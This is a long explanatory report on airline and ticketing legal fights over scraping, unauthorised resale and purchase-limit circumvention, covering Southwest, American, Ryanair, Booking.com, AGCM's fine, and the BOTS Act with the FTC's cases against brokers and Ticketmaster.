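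Southwest took longer to stop other check-in services. LoveCheckIn.org closed in November 2007 after Southwest sued it too, according to a notice Global_Hi_Flyer reposted on FlyerTalk in *3rd Party Automated Check-in shut down*. CheckinSooner, which charged $79 a year and also worked on other airlines, received warning letters for about three years before Southwest sued it. The Dallas Observer's *Federal Suit Reveals Southwest Airlines Would Rather You Didn't 'CheckinSooner'* quotes the airline as saying such sites took away "a touch point with the Customer".

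MySouthwestCheckin tried to avoid the BoardFirst ruling by selling a program that customers ran on their own computers. The Dallas Observer's *Southwest Airlines Takes On Site That Makes It Much Easier and Cheaper* quotes the company as writing, "Our computers don't connect to Southwest's computers — your computer does." Southwest sued anyway, complaining of lost visits and lost chances to sell. MySouthwestCheckin's argument closely resembles the one that worked for Perplexity under the CFAA in August 2026, but it is weaker against a claim of tortious interference.

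### Southwest v. Kiwi.com

Southwest did not let any agency sell its flights online without written approval. Kiwi.com, a Czech online travel agency, had published Southwest's flights without permission for over seven years. Southwest alleged that Kiwi had bought tickets on Southwest's website and resold them to more than 170,000 customers, adding service fees. After sending warning letters, Southwest sued in January 2021 and asked the court to stop the sales while the case continued.

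Kiwi argued that the law had changed since BoardFirst, citing hiQ's first victory over LinkedIn in the Ninth Circuit, in 2019. Judge Ada Brown replied in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) that hiQ's case concerned the CFAA, and that the Ninth Circuit had itself mentioned contract as a remedy left to sites. She added that the Supreme Court had recently vacated the Ninth Circuit's decision. Kiwi also argued that its purchases didn't show it had agreed to the terms, because buying tickets for resale broke them immediately. The judge found no persuasive authority for this. Kiwi had bought over 20,000 flights, each time clicking a purchase button under a sentence accepting the terms.

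The harm to passengers was more serious than in BoardFirst. Kiwi booked without giving Southwest the customer's email address or phone number, so the airline could not tell people that their flight had changed. Southwest produced records of hundreds of complaints and problems. Some customers had paid Kiwi for things that Southwest offered free, such as checked bags. Kiwi also sold "hidden-city" tickets, where the passenger books a connecting flight because it is cheaper than a direct flight to the layover city, then gets off there. These tickets led to confusion over bags, searches for missing passengers and, according to Southwest, several delays. Kiwi stopped selling them on Southwest in April 2021, hoping to narrow the dispute.

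The judge still granted the injunction that September. Southwest had also listed the hotel, car and EarlyBird sales it lost when a customer booked elsewhere, and her opinion did not separate that commercial loss from the harm to passengers, so it is hard to say whether an agency that passed on contact details and added no misleading fees would have done better. Such an agency would probably have done no better on the contract claim, because the terms banned all unauthorised sales. The order also barred Kiwi from publishing Southwest's fares, which a judge who shared Alsup's view of copyright might not have allowed.

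Kiwi had warned that the threat of more such injunctions could end its American business. It appealed on October 28, 2021, and four days later the two companies told the court that they had agreed to settle, according to the law firm Proskauer (2021). They did not disclose the terms. In December, Kiwi accepted a permanent ban on scraping, publishing or selling Southwest's flights (*Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, 2021).

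In all three cases, the defendant gave up before an appeals court could rule. The airlines had also sued near their headquarters, American in Fort Worth and Southwest in Dallas. The rulings are consistent, but they come from a few trial judges in one part of Texas, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow them.

### American v. Skiplagged

Skiplagged's main attraction was hidden-city tickets. It searched for them and booked them on the airline's own website "while disguised as the underlying consumer", in the words of the same district's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2024). The passenger received an ordinary confirmation number from American Airlines and dealt with the airline from then on. Skiplagged also coached customers on what to tell a suspicious gate agent. American sued Skiplagged in August 2023 for breach of contract, interference with contract, copyright and trademark infringement,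 and unfair competition.

After BoardFirst and Kiwi, breach of contract looked like American's best claim against Skiplagged, but it failed because American had waited too long to sue. Texas allows four years to sue for breach, and internal emails showed that American had known about Skiplagged since at least 2016. American replied that each new booking was a new breach. Judge Mark Pittman disagreed, holding that every visit to the site created a new contract, so a user who made several improper bookings would break several contracts once each. He started the clock for all of them when American first learned of the practice, which is puzzling because each contract would seem to have its own four-year limit. Kiwi had complained of a similar delay by Southwest, but Southwest persuaded the judge in that case that the problem had become much worse shortly before it sued. A platform that tolerates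 an intermediary for years before objecting therefore risks losing its contract claim, at least in Texas.

American won its copyright claim over its logo. The claim was within copyright's three-year limit, which restarts with each infringement, because Skiplagged had displayed American's flight symbol on its site as late as August 2023. The judge rejected the fair use defence, partly because American had never authorised Skiplagged to sell its tickets. He left the trademark claim for a jury.

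In October 2024 the jury awarded American $4.7 million in damages and another $4.7 million of Skiplagged's revenue, as HPPR's *Ticketing website Skiplagged ordered to pay American Airlines $9.4 million* (2024) reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Affirms American Airlines' $9 Million Copyright Verdict* (2025), the total came down from $23.7 million because the jury found that American could have avoided $14.3 million of its losses. The jury also found that Skiplagged's use of American's trademarks was fair. Pittman upheld both findings in May 2025 and refused to revive the contract claims, as Keckley (2025) reported in *Judge Affirms $9.4M Verdict For American Airlines In IP Case*.

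American also got a permanent injunction and said it would appeal over the use of its name, but Skiplagged kept operating. Skift's *Skiplagged Ordered to Pay $9.4 Million to American Airlines* put hidden-city tickets at about 30% of the flights booked on the site at the time of the May ruling. The $9.4 million is a heavy penalty for a company with 20 employees, by Skift's count (2024). But the claim that succeeded concerned American's logo, and a text-only list of flights would have avoided it. An AI agent that never shows its user an airline's logo gives the airline even fewer grounds to sue.

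### Distribution contracts and a new data standard

Airlines could not use lawsuits in this way to force the big reservation systems out of the market, because Sabre and its two main competitors, Amadeus and Travelport, brought in too many bookings, especially from business travellers, who often pay the highest fares. The two sides bargained over fees, ranking and access to fares, and went to court mainly to improve their bargaining position.

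By this time American no longer controlled the display it had invented. Around 2010 it began pressing travel agencies to connect directly to its own computers, which would have avoided the reservation systems' booking fees. In January 2011 Sabre announced that it would drop American's flights a month earlier than planned, and it changed how it displayed them. American complained that Sabre was pushing its fares down the list, where agents would miss them. With the federal rules gone, American had to rely on its contract. A Texas judge temporarily stopped the change, according to International Business Times' *American wins court order against Sabre over fares*. The companies settled in 2012 and renewed their agreement. In 2021 American tried to block a new Sabre display called New Airline Storefront, but a Fort Worth judge refused, as Posgate (2021) reported in *Tarrant County Court Denies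 Injunction in American-Sabre Courtroom Fight*.

Antitrust law helped even less. US Airways, which later merged with American, sued Sabre in 2011 over the terms of its distribution contract. In December 2016 a jury found that the contract violated federal antitrust law and awarded damages that, once automatically tripled, came to about $15 million. Fortune (2016) reported that Sabre would fight the verdict, and an appeals court threw it out in 2019. At a second trial in 2022, the jury found that Sabre had unlawfully kept a monopoly but awarded the airline one dollar.

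New technology offered airlines more control over their fares. The reservation systems exchanged messages with airlines in a compact format from the 1980s, which handled schedules and standard fares well but was poor at bundles of seats, bags and meals. In 2012 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, launched a data standard called New Distribution Capability (NDC). Previously, airlines filed their fares in advance and the reservation system assembled the options for the travel agent. With NDC, the agent's software sends the request to the airline, whose computers put together an offer and send it back. The airline can choose what to offer and at what price when the request arrives, and can take into account who is asking. NDC is a form of approved access. The agency gets richer and more reliable information than a scraper could collect, and the airline regains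 much of the control it used to give up to the reservation system.

Agencies had little reason to pay for new software for the airlines' sake, so airlines made the old reservation systems less attractive to use. Lufthansa was first, adding a €16 surcharge in September 2015 to each ticket booked through a reservation system. British Airways and Air France-KLM later added their own. A surcharge makes the airline's preferred route cheaper by comparison but leaves every fare on the agent's screen. American took the harsher step of removing fares from the screen.

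### What American's restrictions cost it

In April 2023 American withdrew about 40% of its fares from the older systems, leaving them available through NDC and on its own website. It also cut its sales staff and offered fewer discounts to corporate customers. In early 2024 it announced that travellers would earn frequent-flyer miles on tickets bought through an outside agency only if that agency had moved enough of its bookings to NDC. American was betting that customers wanted its flights enough to book them through whichever channels it chose.

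Many of them booked with Delta or United instead. In May 2024 American lowered its forecast for the quarter and announced that its chief commercial officer, Vasu Raja, was leaving. Robert Isom, the chief executive, admitted that the airline had moved too fast and executed the plan badly. American cancelled the restriction on miles and began putting fares back into the older systems. That July it told investors that the strategy would cost it about $1.5 billion in revenue over the year, nearly 3% of the $54 billion it eventually took in.

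The $1.5 billion figure covers American's whole sales strategy, and nobody outside the airline can separate the effect of the missing fares from that of the smaller sales team and smaller discounts. The new management also had a motive to blame a departed colleague's plan for a disappointing year. Still, the figure is about 160 times what the jury made Skiplagged pay. American could shut out a small website at little risk to its own sales, since most of that website's customers would still need to fly. But when it made booking harder for the agencies that served its best customers, those agencies could sell tickets on other airlines.

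Southwest had kept its fares off online travel agencies for decades and built its brand on selling directly, so it had less to lose than other airlines by continuing to do so. But it let Google Flights start showing its fares in May 2024 and began selling through Expedia in early 2025, a little over three years after a court permanently barred Kiwi from selling Southwest's fares.

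## What did Ryanair gain and lose by blocking online travel agencies?

Ryanair, an Irish low-cost carrier and Europe's largest airline by passenger numbers, had a much bigger problem with unauthorised sellers than Southwest, which sued them one at a time. Online travel agencies with no licence from Ryanair sold 23% of its flights, or roughly 18 million, between March 2022 and February 2023, according to testimony that Judge William Bryson summarised in the Delaware federal court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Ryanair had already established in the PR Aviation case that EU database law does not prevent a website from banning scraping in its terms, but the ban had not stopped the agencies.

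Unusually, much of what Ryanair did next is known from its own emails. In March 2024 Irish officials searched its Dublin offices on behalf of the Italian competition authority (AGCM). Ryanair went to court in both countries to keep the documents from AGCM, which could not use them until that November. AGCM's *Bollettino Settimanale* (2025) quotes Ryanair's staff at length from these documents, though AGCM chose the quotations to support its case against the airline.

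### Checking passengers' faces

Ryanair's staff called online agencies "Pinks" internally, and the company called them "pirates" in public. An internal email from February 2023 listed two aims: to get customers to book with Ryanair instead of an agency, and to get those who had already used an agency to "book direct next time". In mid-April Ryanair began extending an identity check, a few departure airports at a time, to every booking it could trace to an online agency.

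When Ryanair's system flagged a booking, Ryanair locked the booking and emailed the passenger. To check in online, the passenger had to open a Ryanair account, supply contact details and prove their identity, either by letting software compare their face with their passport photo or by sending a signature and a copy of a document. Anyone who did neither had to go to Ryanair's airport desk at least an hour before departure and pay a check-in fee of up to €75. People who booked a friend's ticket on ryanair.com did not have to do any of this.

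Ryanair had already used a similar check on some agency bookings, and about 600,000 passengers had completed it online in the year to February 2023. By September 2023, the wider version covered 10% to 15% of all Ranair bookings on flights within, to or from Italy. Online agencies had made 20% to 30% of bookings the year before, so AGCM concluded that the check applied to most agency bookings. Its published ranges are also consistent with half or fewer.

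According to an internal document, more than 55% of customers who contacted customer service found the check difficult or impossible to complete. The check also came too late to keep agencies out, because the agency had already sold the ticket. It could only discourage the passenger from using an agency again.

### Blocking the payment

Ryanair used Shield, a program it had run since at least 2020, to stop the sale itself. A Ryanair data scientist explained at the Delaware trial how it worked in 2022 and early 2023. Shield looked for bots when a visitor searched for flights, chose seats or paid. Its test at the payment page had to be quick because a real customer would not wait long, so it missed some bots. After payment, Shield ran a slower analysis and added any bot it found to a block list. Hosting Shield cost Ryanair about $240,000 in the year to August 2023, before salaries, a small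 sum for a company with annual revenue of almost €14 billion.

On November 10, 2023, Ryanair released a stronger version in all its markets. It rejected payments from cards it classed as business cards, since agencies often paid with those. Ryanair also deleted large numbers of accounts linked to agency bookings, according to AGCM's press release *Ryanair DAC and its parent company Ryanair Holdings plc fined*. These measures cut four agencies' sales of Ryanair tickets almost to zero within a week, according to figures an industry association gave AGCM.

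Three days after the release, some agencies were selling Ryanair flights again. Ryanair said in its weekly report that the bots were trying different cards and booking patterns, and that agencies sometimes booked by hand instead. From late November until March 2024, staff kept a daily list of which agencies were "ON" or "OFF". They made test bookings to see how agencies were getting past Shield, then adjusted it. In December Trip.com was paying through a PayPal account funded from China, and several other agencies later did the same. In March a test booking through eDreams, a Spanish agency, was paid for with Apple Pay from a device supposedly in Britain, using a card issued in the United States.

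Shield also blocked some ordinary customers. One man could not buy a ticket because his internet address kept changing country, probably because of a VPN, which routes a user's traffic through servers elsewhere. Customer service then failed to unblock him properly, leaving him stuck in a loop. The data scientist had testified that agencies' bots were behind more than 99% of the purchases Shield blocked, but that figure predates the stronger version. By January 2024, Ryanair's reports said it was still working to reduce false positives.

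### What the missing bookings cost

Six days after the stronger Shield went live, Ryanair's chief executive reported a significant fall in bookings. The report attributed the fall to agencies having stopped selling Ryanair's flights and did not mention Shield. AGCM found that other documents, some meant for the public and some for Ryanair's own oversight bodies, also blamed the agencies for the interruption and left out Shield. In August 2025, Humphries's Reuters article *Ryanair and Booking.com reach tickets deal after long legal dispute* still said that agencies had suddenly stopped selling the flights in December 2023 after legal and regulatory pressure.

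Humphries also reported that the loss of the agencies contributed to a fall of around 10% in Ryanair's average fares over the two summer quarters of 2024. An airline that loses its usual sellers can cut prices to fill its seats, so passengers who booked on ryanair.com that summer may have benefited. It is unclear how much of the fall the missing agencies caused, but Ryanair lost some money by taking control of its sales, as American had when it pulled fares from the older reservation systems.

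Ryanair also gained from the blocking. According to Bird & Bird's *The Italian Competition Authority has sanctioned Ryanair for abuse of dominant position*, AGCM found that traffic to Ryanair's website and the site's revenue, including sales of services other than flights, both rose significantly while agency bookings fell. Southwest had wanted the same kind of extra sales from BoardFirst's customers.

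### From blocking to approved access

In early 2024 Ryanair began offering agencies partnership agreements. Kiwi.com, Expedia and Lastminute were among those that signed. AGCM found that Ryanair continued to pressure agencies by periodically blocking bookings and calling those that had not signed "pirate OTAs".

Ryanair reached its agreement with Booking Holdings, the owner of Booking.com, Kayak, Priceline and Agoda, in August 2025. According to Aviation Business News' *Ryanair ends ‘pirates’ dispute with Booking Holdings’ deal*, customers would see transparent prices, get flight updates directly from Ryanair, and have access to their Ryanair accounts without the identity check. An agency that signed therefore gave up some control over its relationship with the customer, and in return could sell Ryanair's flights without changing its payment method every few weeks.

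The 2024 agreements also seriously limited agencies' ability to combine Ryanair's flights with other services. In Italy in 2022, 31% of online agencies' Ryanair bookings, and 63% by value, also included another airline's flight or a service such as a hotel. Ryanair's economists thought Kiwi.com's data were inconsistent, but they still calculated 58% by value when they excluded those data.

High-street agencies got a separate system called Travel Agent Direct, which had a similar restriction and, according to Bird & Bird, no promotional fares. Fiavet, an Italian association of travel agents, told AGCM that Ryanair kept its lowest fares for its own website even after agencies had signed agreements with it, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Ryanair did not clearly deny this when it responded to the fine, saying that its agreements protected the availability of "the lowest promotional fares on ryanair.com".

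In April 2025 Ryanair made its full white-label service available to online agencies through an iframe, a window in one web page that displays a page from elsewhere. The traveller stays on the agency's site, but Ryanair supplies the booking page inside the window. AGCM said that this also made it possible to connect through APIs, which let an agency put a Ryanair flight in the same basket as a hotel or another airline's return flight. AGCM accepted that these connections, "if properly implemented", could restore effective competition, and it found that the abuse had lasted at least until that April. It thus treated approved access on better terms as a sufficient remedy, and did not require Ryanair to let agencies scrape its site.

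### A verdict of exactly $5,000

Ryanair sued Booking.com and four related companies in Delaware in September 2020 under the CFAA. Booking.com used a partner, Etraveli, to book Ryanair flights, and Ryanair argued that Booking.com was liable for inducing Etraveli to enter the airline's site.

Judge Bryson narrowed the case before trial. Anyone could open nearly every page of ryanair.com, so he held that visiting those pages was not unauthorised, even after Ryanair sent warning letters. The payment page required an account, and Ryanair let some people create accounts while blocking others, so entering that page after a warning letter could break the law. *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, a legal commentary, notes that this view is consistent with *Power Ventures*. Bryson still threw out the claim that websites most often bring, which requires the intruder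 to obtain information, because the payment page held only what the user had typed in.

In July 2024 a jury found for Ryanair on two of its remaining claims, one involving intent to defraud. Ryanair's trial lawyers wrote on JD Supra that this appeared to be the first civil CFAA claim decided by a jury. Ryanair said the verdict would help end unauthorised scraping by booking sites, according to The Irish Times' *US court rules in favour of Ryanair against Booking.com in screen-scraping case* (2024). But the jury put the harm at $5,000, the statute's minimum loss. No real loss would match that figure exactly, and McCarthy (2025), in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, attributes it to an instruction that confused the jurors.

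Ryanair had claimed about $177,000 for one year. In January 2025 Bryson went through the claim item by item and overturned the verdict.

| Cost | Ryanair's claim | Why Bryson rejected or reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Online identity checks | $9,912 | Ryanair charged passengers for the checks |
| Customer service staff | $112,000 | Ryanair could not show how much of the work came from false customer details |
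| Hosting Shield | $5,362 | Ryanair had cost data for only half the year, which supported at most $2,458 |
| Navitaire, the booking database | $49,234 | Navitaire charged the same fee for direct bookings |

Better records on Shield might not have saved the verdict. Booking.com calculated that filling in the missing months would bring the hosting cost to $4,886, and Bryson thought even that was slightly too high. Booking.com made only 2.8% of the bookings that came through agencies, so Ryanair could attribute to it only 2.8% of the cost of blocking them all. An airline can spend a lot on blocking dozens of agencies and still not have a big enough loss to sue any one of them. Ryanair also lost part of its claim because it billed passengers for the identity checks.

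Ryanair appealed to the Third Circuit in March 2025. That July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Defendant-Appellee* (2025). It and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press both supported Booking.com but objected to part of the lower court's reasoning, and the Reporters Committee warned that the court's reading of the CFAA would harm journalists who collect data from websites. The two companies then agreed to drop the appeal, according to TipRanks' *Ryanair to end appeal in Booking.com suit, Irish Independent reports*, and announced their partnership on August 26. The Third Circuit therefore never ruled, and Bryson's judgment stands.

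After five years, Ryanair had won neither damages nor an injunction in the Delaware case. Yet Booking.com signed Ryanair's agreement seven months after winning. The ruling meant that Booking.com owed Ryanair nothing under the CFAA, but it didn't require Ryanair to sell Booking.com tickets or switch off Shield.

Ryanair gained more from its earlier lawsuits against Expedia in Ireland and Washington state. The companies settled on undisclosed terms, and Ryanair's flights were then missing from Expedia's sites, according to Skift's *Ryanair and Expedia Settle Screen-Scraping Lawsuits on 2 Continents*. The flights returned only when Expedia signed an agreement.

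By August 2025 eDreams was the last online agency still in dispute with Ryanair, according to Travel Extra, an Irish travel publication. Ryanair is suing it in Ireland for scraping and overcharging. In July 2026 the Irish High Court rejected eDreams' argument that Irish courts had no jurisdiction (Corry, 2026, *Ryanair wins jurisdictional case against Edreams in High Court*). The court has not yet decided whether the scraping was unlawful. eDreams had earlier given the court a permanent undertaking not to use Travel Agent Direct, a system meant for high-street agencies, after Ryanair accused it of using the system to resell flights at inflated prices. If the accusation is right, eDreams used that system to get around Ryanair's block.

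### The Italian fine

In December 2025 AGCM fined Ryanair and its parent company €255,761,692 for abusing a dominant position between April 2023 and at least April 2025. The fine equals about 1.8% of the group's yearly revenue and nearly 9% of its revenue in Italy.

AGCM had to show that Ryanair was dominant before it could find abuse, so the definition of the market was crucial. It chose scheduled flights within Italy and between Italy and the rest of Europe, treated as something travel agencies need to do business. Ryanair carried 38% to 40% of passengers in that market, which is low for a finding of dominance in European law, and AGCM also relied on other evidence. Ryanair had more than twice the share of its nearest rival and about half of all domestic passengers. Its flights also made up 48% of online agencies' bookings in Italy in 2022, though only 30% by value, and an agency could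 not easily replace them.

In AGCM's theory of harm, Ryanair both supplies agencies and competes with them, since its website sells flights and other travel services. Most Italian travellers compare sites before they buy. If an agency can't show the country's biggest airline, its comparison is less useful and fewer people visit. It then loses sales of hotels and other airlines' flights as well as Ryanair tickets. A Booking.com study found that, among people who bought at least two travel services from the same site, 74% of those who bought a flight also bought accommodation.

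According to Bird & Bird, the abuse AGCM punished was Ryanair's whole campaign of identity checks, intermittent blocking, public attacks and restrictive contracts, not simply its refusal to sell through agencies. It is therefore uncertain whether Ryanair would have broken the law by consistently refusing to deal with any agency, as Southwest did for decades.

Ryanair said it would appeal immediately and denied that it was dominant. It relied mainly on a January 2024 judgment of the Milan Court of Appeal, in a dispute with Lastminute, which held that its direct sales model "undoubtedly" benefited consumers. The court accepted that selling directly removes the cost of intermediaries, according to Aviation News Online's *Ryanair says it will 'immediately appeal' €256m fine for 'abusive strategy'*. AGCM replied that the Milan case covered 2005 to 2021, before the conduct it was punishing. This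 is a good answer on dominance, because Ryanair only overtook Alitalia on domestic routes in 2021, but a weaker one on consumer benefit, since cutting out an intermediary saves money in any year.

Ryanair has since appealed, according to FTN News' *Ryanair Wins Italy Court Battle Over Covid Flight Fine*. In May 2026 it cited a ruling by Italy's Council of State as proof that AGCM treats it unfairly. That ruling concerned a much smaller fine over pandemic cancellations and settles nothing about travel agencies.

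Whatever happens on appeal, the agencies got no help from AGCM when they most needed it. In spring 2024 AGCM considered ordering Ryanair to change its conduct, but it decided in May that the case was not urgent enough. By the time it imposed the fine, the conduct had been over for eight months and most of the big agencies had signed with Ryanair.

### Did Ryanair protect customers or exclude competitors?

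Ryanair's complaint about customer details was well founded. Its expert made ten test bookings through Booking.com in 2023, and Ryanair received the wrong email address and the wrong payment card every time. A Ryanair executive testified that some refunds had gone to agencies' cards and never reached the customer. Southwest had also been unable to tell Kiwi.com's customers about flight changes because it lacked their contact details. The problem was less serious for Booking.com's customers, since the expert still got his flight confirmations at the addresses he had given. But in the part of his opinion that favored Ryanair, Bryson agreed that false details had damaged the airline's data.

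The emails about Pinks point to a different motive, and so does an email recording a request to end free airport check-in for passengers who had booked through an agency. The terms Ryanair demanded also point to that motive. Requiring agencies to pass on the customer's email address addresses missed flight changes, and requiring transparent prices addresses overcharging. Restricting the sale of a Ryanair flight together with a hotel addresses neither problem, and it is the strongest evidence for AGCM's view.

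Ryanair's best reply is that agencies ignored its letters for years and agreed to pass on real contact details only after it blocked them with Shield. That is probably true. Shield did more than the Delaware lawsuit to get agencies to negotiate, and the contracts that followed fixed a problem that neither side could fix alone. But this argument only justifies blocking an agency until it hands over the customer's details, not making it stop selling hotels with the flight.

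## Why have ticket bots survived laws written against them?

Ryanair's fight with travel agencies ended mostly in contracts. American lawmakers instead tried a ban to stop ticket brokers, firms that buy tickets to resell at a profit. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around a ticket seller's purchase limits. Ten years later, brokers still buy millions of tickets because the Act did nothing about the gap between a ticket's original price and what fans will pay.

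### What a broker can afford to spend

Suppose a concert ticket costs $100 and resells for $250. The $150 difference goes to whoever buys first. It exists because someone, usually the artist, set the price below what the keenest or richest fans would pay. Artists mostly determine both the prices and the purchase limits on Ticketmaster, the largest US ticket seller, according to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, And Other Relief* (2025) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

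Fees reduce the broker's $150 profit. The FTC alleges that Ticketmaster's mandatory fees could add 30% or more to the listed price, and at 30% the $100 ticket costs $130. If the resale site keeps 15% of the $250 resale price, the broker receives $212.50 and makes $82.50. With a limit of four tickets per customer, the broker can make $330 from each account.

The broker can't know in advance which accounts will get through. The most it can spend on one attempt without losing money is

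*q* × *n* × ((1 − *f*) × *V* − *C*)

where *q* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *n* the purchase limit, *f* the resale site's cut, *V* the resale price and *C* the cost of the ticket with fees. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the broker can spend up to $33 on each. A phone number, a virtual card number and a borrowed internet address should cost much less than that, and the broker can use them again at the next sale. A fan may want the ticket just as much but has only one account.

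At these prices a broker can pay people to buy tickets. Elite Events and Tickets, a broker near Augusta, Georgia, allegedly advertised jobs paying $400 to $600 a week and recruited hundreds of buyers, many in countries such as Egypt and the Philippines, as Sicurella reported in *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026). Seven tickets at $82.50 would cover a $500 weekly wage.

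Real profits vary a lot from show to show. The government has sued two other brokers, Key Investment Group in Maryland and REPS & Co. in San Diego, and its allegations about four concerts are detailed enough to calculate what each account earned. The figures come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) and Giacomazzo's *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (2026).

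| Concert | Broker | Accounts | Tickets | Profit per ticket | Profit per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift, 2023 | Key Investment Group | 49 | 273 | $437 | $2,433 |
| Bruce Springsteen, 2023 | Key Investment Group | 277 | 1,530 | $14 | $75 |
| Beyoncé, 2023 | REPS & Co. | about 1,300 | 7,624 | $109 | $641 |
| Pitbull, 2024 | REPS & Co. | 700 | 5,430 | $22 | $171 |

The Maryland court called Key Investment Group's takings "revenue", but nobody resells a Springsteen ticket for $14, so the figures are presumably profits.

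These were some of the more profitable events. Overall, REPS allegedly spent more than $1.3 billion on 18.5 million tickets and made a profit of at least $120.8 million, which is about $6.50 a ticket, or a 9% return. It seems to be a bulk business in which large profits on a few popular events make up for many tickets that sell for barely more than they cost. A fairly small extra cost per ticket could therefore eliminate much of the trade, though brokers would still seek tickets to Taylor Swift concerts.

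This spending doesn't add any seats. In a 2014 study of rock concerts, the economists Phillip Leslie and Alan Sorensen estimated that resale moves tickets to people who value them more, but that the effort of buying early and the costs of reselling use up much of the gain.

### Lawsuits before the ban

Ticketmaster sued the makers of ticket-buying software long before Congress passed a law about it. In 2007, a federal judge in Los Angeles ordered one of them, RMG, to stop supplying programs that got past the protections on Ticketmaster's site. She thought Ticketmaster was likely to win on contract and copyright, because anyone who used the site in breach of its terms was making unlicensed copies of its pages in a computer's memory. She also accepted a claim under the DMCA, since the software defeated a CAPTCHA. The hacking claim was weaker because Ticketmaster had not shown a loss of $5,000.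 Ryanair later lost its verdict against Booking.com over the same minimum. The court awarded Ticketmaster about $18 million the following year, but the order bound only RMG, and brokers could get similar software from other programmers.

In 2010, federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged four men connected with a broker called Wiseguy Tickets with wire fraud and violations of the CFAA. Wiseguy had used a network of computers to pose as individual buyers and obtain more than a million tickets, at a profit of over $25 million. Three of the men pleaded guilty that November, and in 2011 the two owners received probation instead of prison. The prosecutors had relied partly on the theory that Wiseguy's access was unauthorised because it broke the ticket sellers' terms. That theory would be harder to defend after the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren*.

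New York State banned ticket bots in 2010, but *Obstructed View*, a January 2016 report by the state's attorney general, showed that the ban had done little. One broker's bot had bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden in a minute, despite a limit of four. The report also blamed the industry for reserving many tickets for presales and insiders. On average, only 46% of tickets went on sale to the general public, and fans without access to a presale had to compete with bots for them.

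The attorney general asked for criminal penalties for using bots, a cap on resale markups, and an end to New York's restrictions on non-transferable tickets. The last two would have reduced what brokers could earn. Congress banned the use of bots that December but did not cap markups.

### What the BOTS Act prohibits

The Act prohibits circumventing a security measure or other control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or to protect the order in which people buy. It also prohibits selling a ticket obtained that way if the person selling it took part in the circumvention, had the ability to control it, or knew or should have known about it.

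The BOTS Act is narrow. It covers only public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, as the Justice Department explained in one of the first complaints under the Act. The ban applies only if the seller has posted a ticket limit or purchasing rule. The Act doesn't limit resale prices, so a broker who stays within the posted limits can resell for whatever fans will pay. Only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce it, so neither Ticketmaster nor a fan who missed out can sue under it.

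The FTC first used the Act in 2021, against three New York brokers that had allegedly bought tens of thousands of tickets with automated software. The settlements imposed more than $31 million in civil penalties, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not pay the full amount, according to the FTC. The Justice Department put the penalty against one of them, Just In Time Tickets, at $11.2 million. Another, Concert Specials, had already promised New York State not to use bots.

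The FTC then did nothing more with the Act for over four years. It returned to the subject after President Trump issued an executive order on ticketing in March 2025.

### Brokers that say they don't use bots

In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker, alleging that it had bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. The Maryland judge later cited 107,265 tickets over roughly the same period, without explaining the difference.

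Ticketmaster checks whether purchases come from separate accounts, cards and internet addresses, so the broker Key Investment Group allegedly posed as thousands of different customers. It had more than 13,000 accounts, some under invented names and hundreds bought from strangers. When Ticketmaster texted a code to an account's phone number, the broker could receive it through a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards.

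Key Investment Group, a ticket broker, denied using bots. Key Investment Group (2025) had filed its own suit a month before the FTC sued, arguing that the BOTS Act was unconstitutionally vague for resellers like itself. A judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because the broker could make the same argument in the FTC's case, as Koenig reported in *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case* (2026). The broker was already making it there, but its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rested mainly on the claim that the Act applies only to bots.

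The statute uses the word "bot" only in its title and applies to "any person" who circumvents a seller's controls. The FTC still has to prove its allegations, but in April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that people working together could do the same harm as software. Two senators, including one of the law's drafters, had told him that Congress was worried about scalpers who cheated, whatever tools they used.

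Under this ruling, the Act would cover an AI agent that opened a dozen accounts to get around a purchase limit, but usually not one that bought two tickets through its user's own account. An agent that solved a CAPTCHA to buy those two tickets would be a harder case, because the seller could argue that the CAPTCHA protected the order of the queue.

The FTC and the Justice Department sued REPS in October 2026 over similar methods on a much larger scale. REPS allegedly hired workers in the Philippines and gave staff a troubleshooting guide, the "Error Bible", that explained how to get around Ticketmaster's restrictions. It resold tickets on StubHub, SeatGeek and Vivid Seats, according to Alston's *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (2026). An organisation representing talent agents and managers welcomed the suit and blamed "an army of bots", as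 Houghton reported in *Live Music Industry News* (2026). The government does allege that REPS used bots, but much of the operation it describes relied on workers using a great many accounts, which better bot detection would not necessarily have stopped.

### The case against Ticketmaster

Key Investment Group also argued in its defence that Ticketmaster had known about its purchases since at least 2018 and approved of them. The Maryland judge did not yet decide whether this was true, but said the Act applies however vigorously a seller enforces its own rules. The FTC evidently took the accusation seriously, because a month after suing the broker, it and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation.

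According to the complaint, Ticketmaster let brokers use multiple accounts to exceed its ticket limits because it made money when they resold the tickets. When a broker resells a ticket through Ticketmaster's own resale service, the company collects fees from both the broker and the new buyer, on top of the fees from the first sale. Its resale fees came to $3.7 billion between 2019 and 2024. The FTC quotes an email in which a senior executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers who break the limits.

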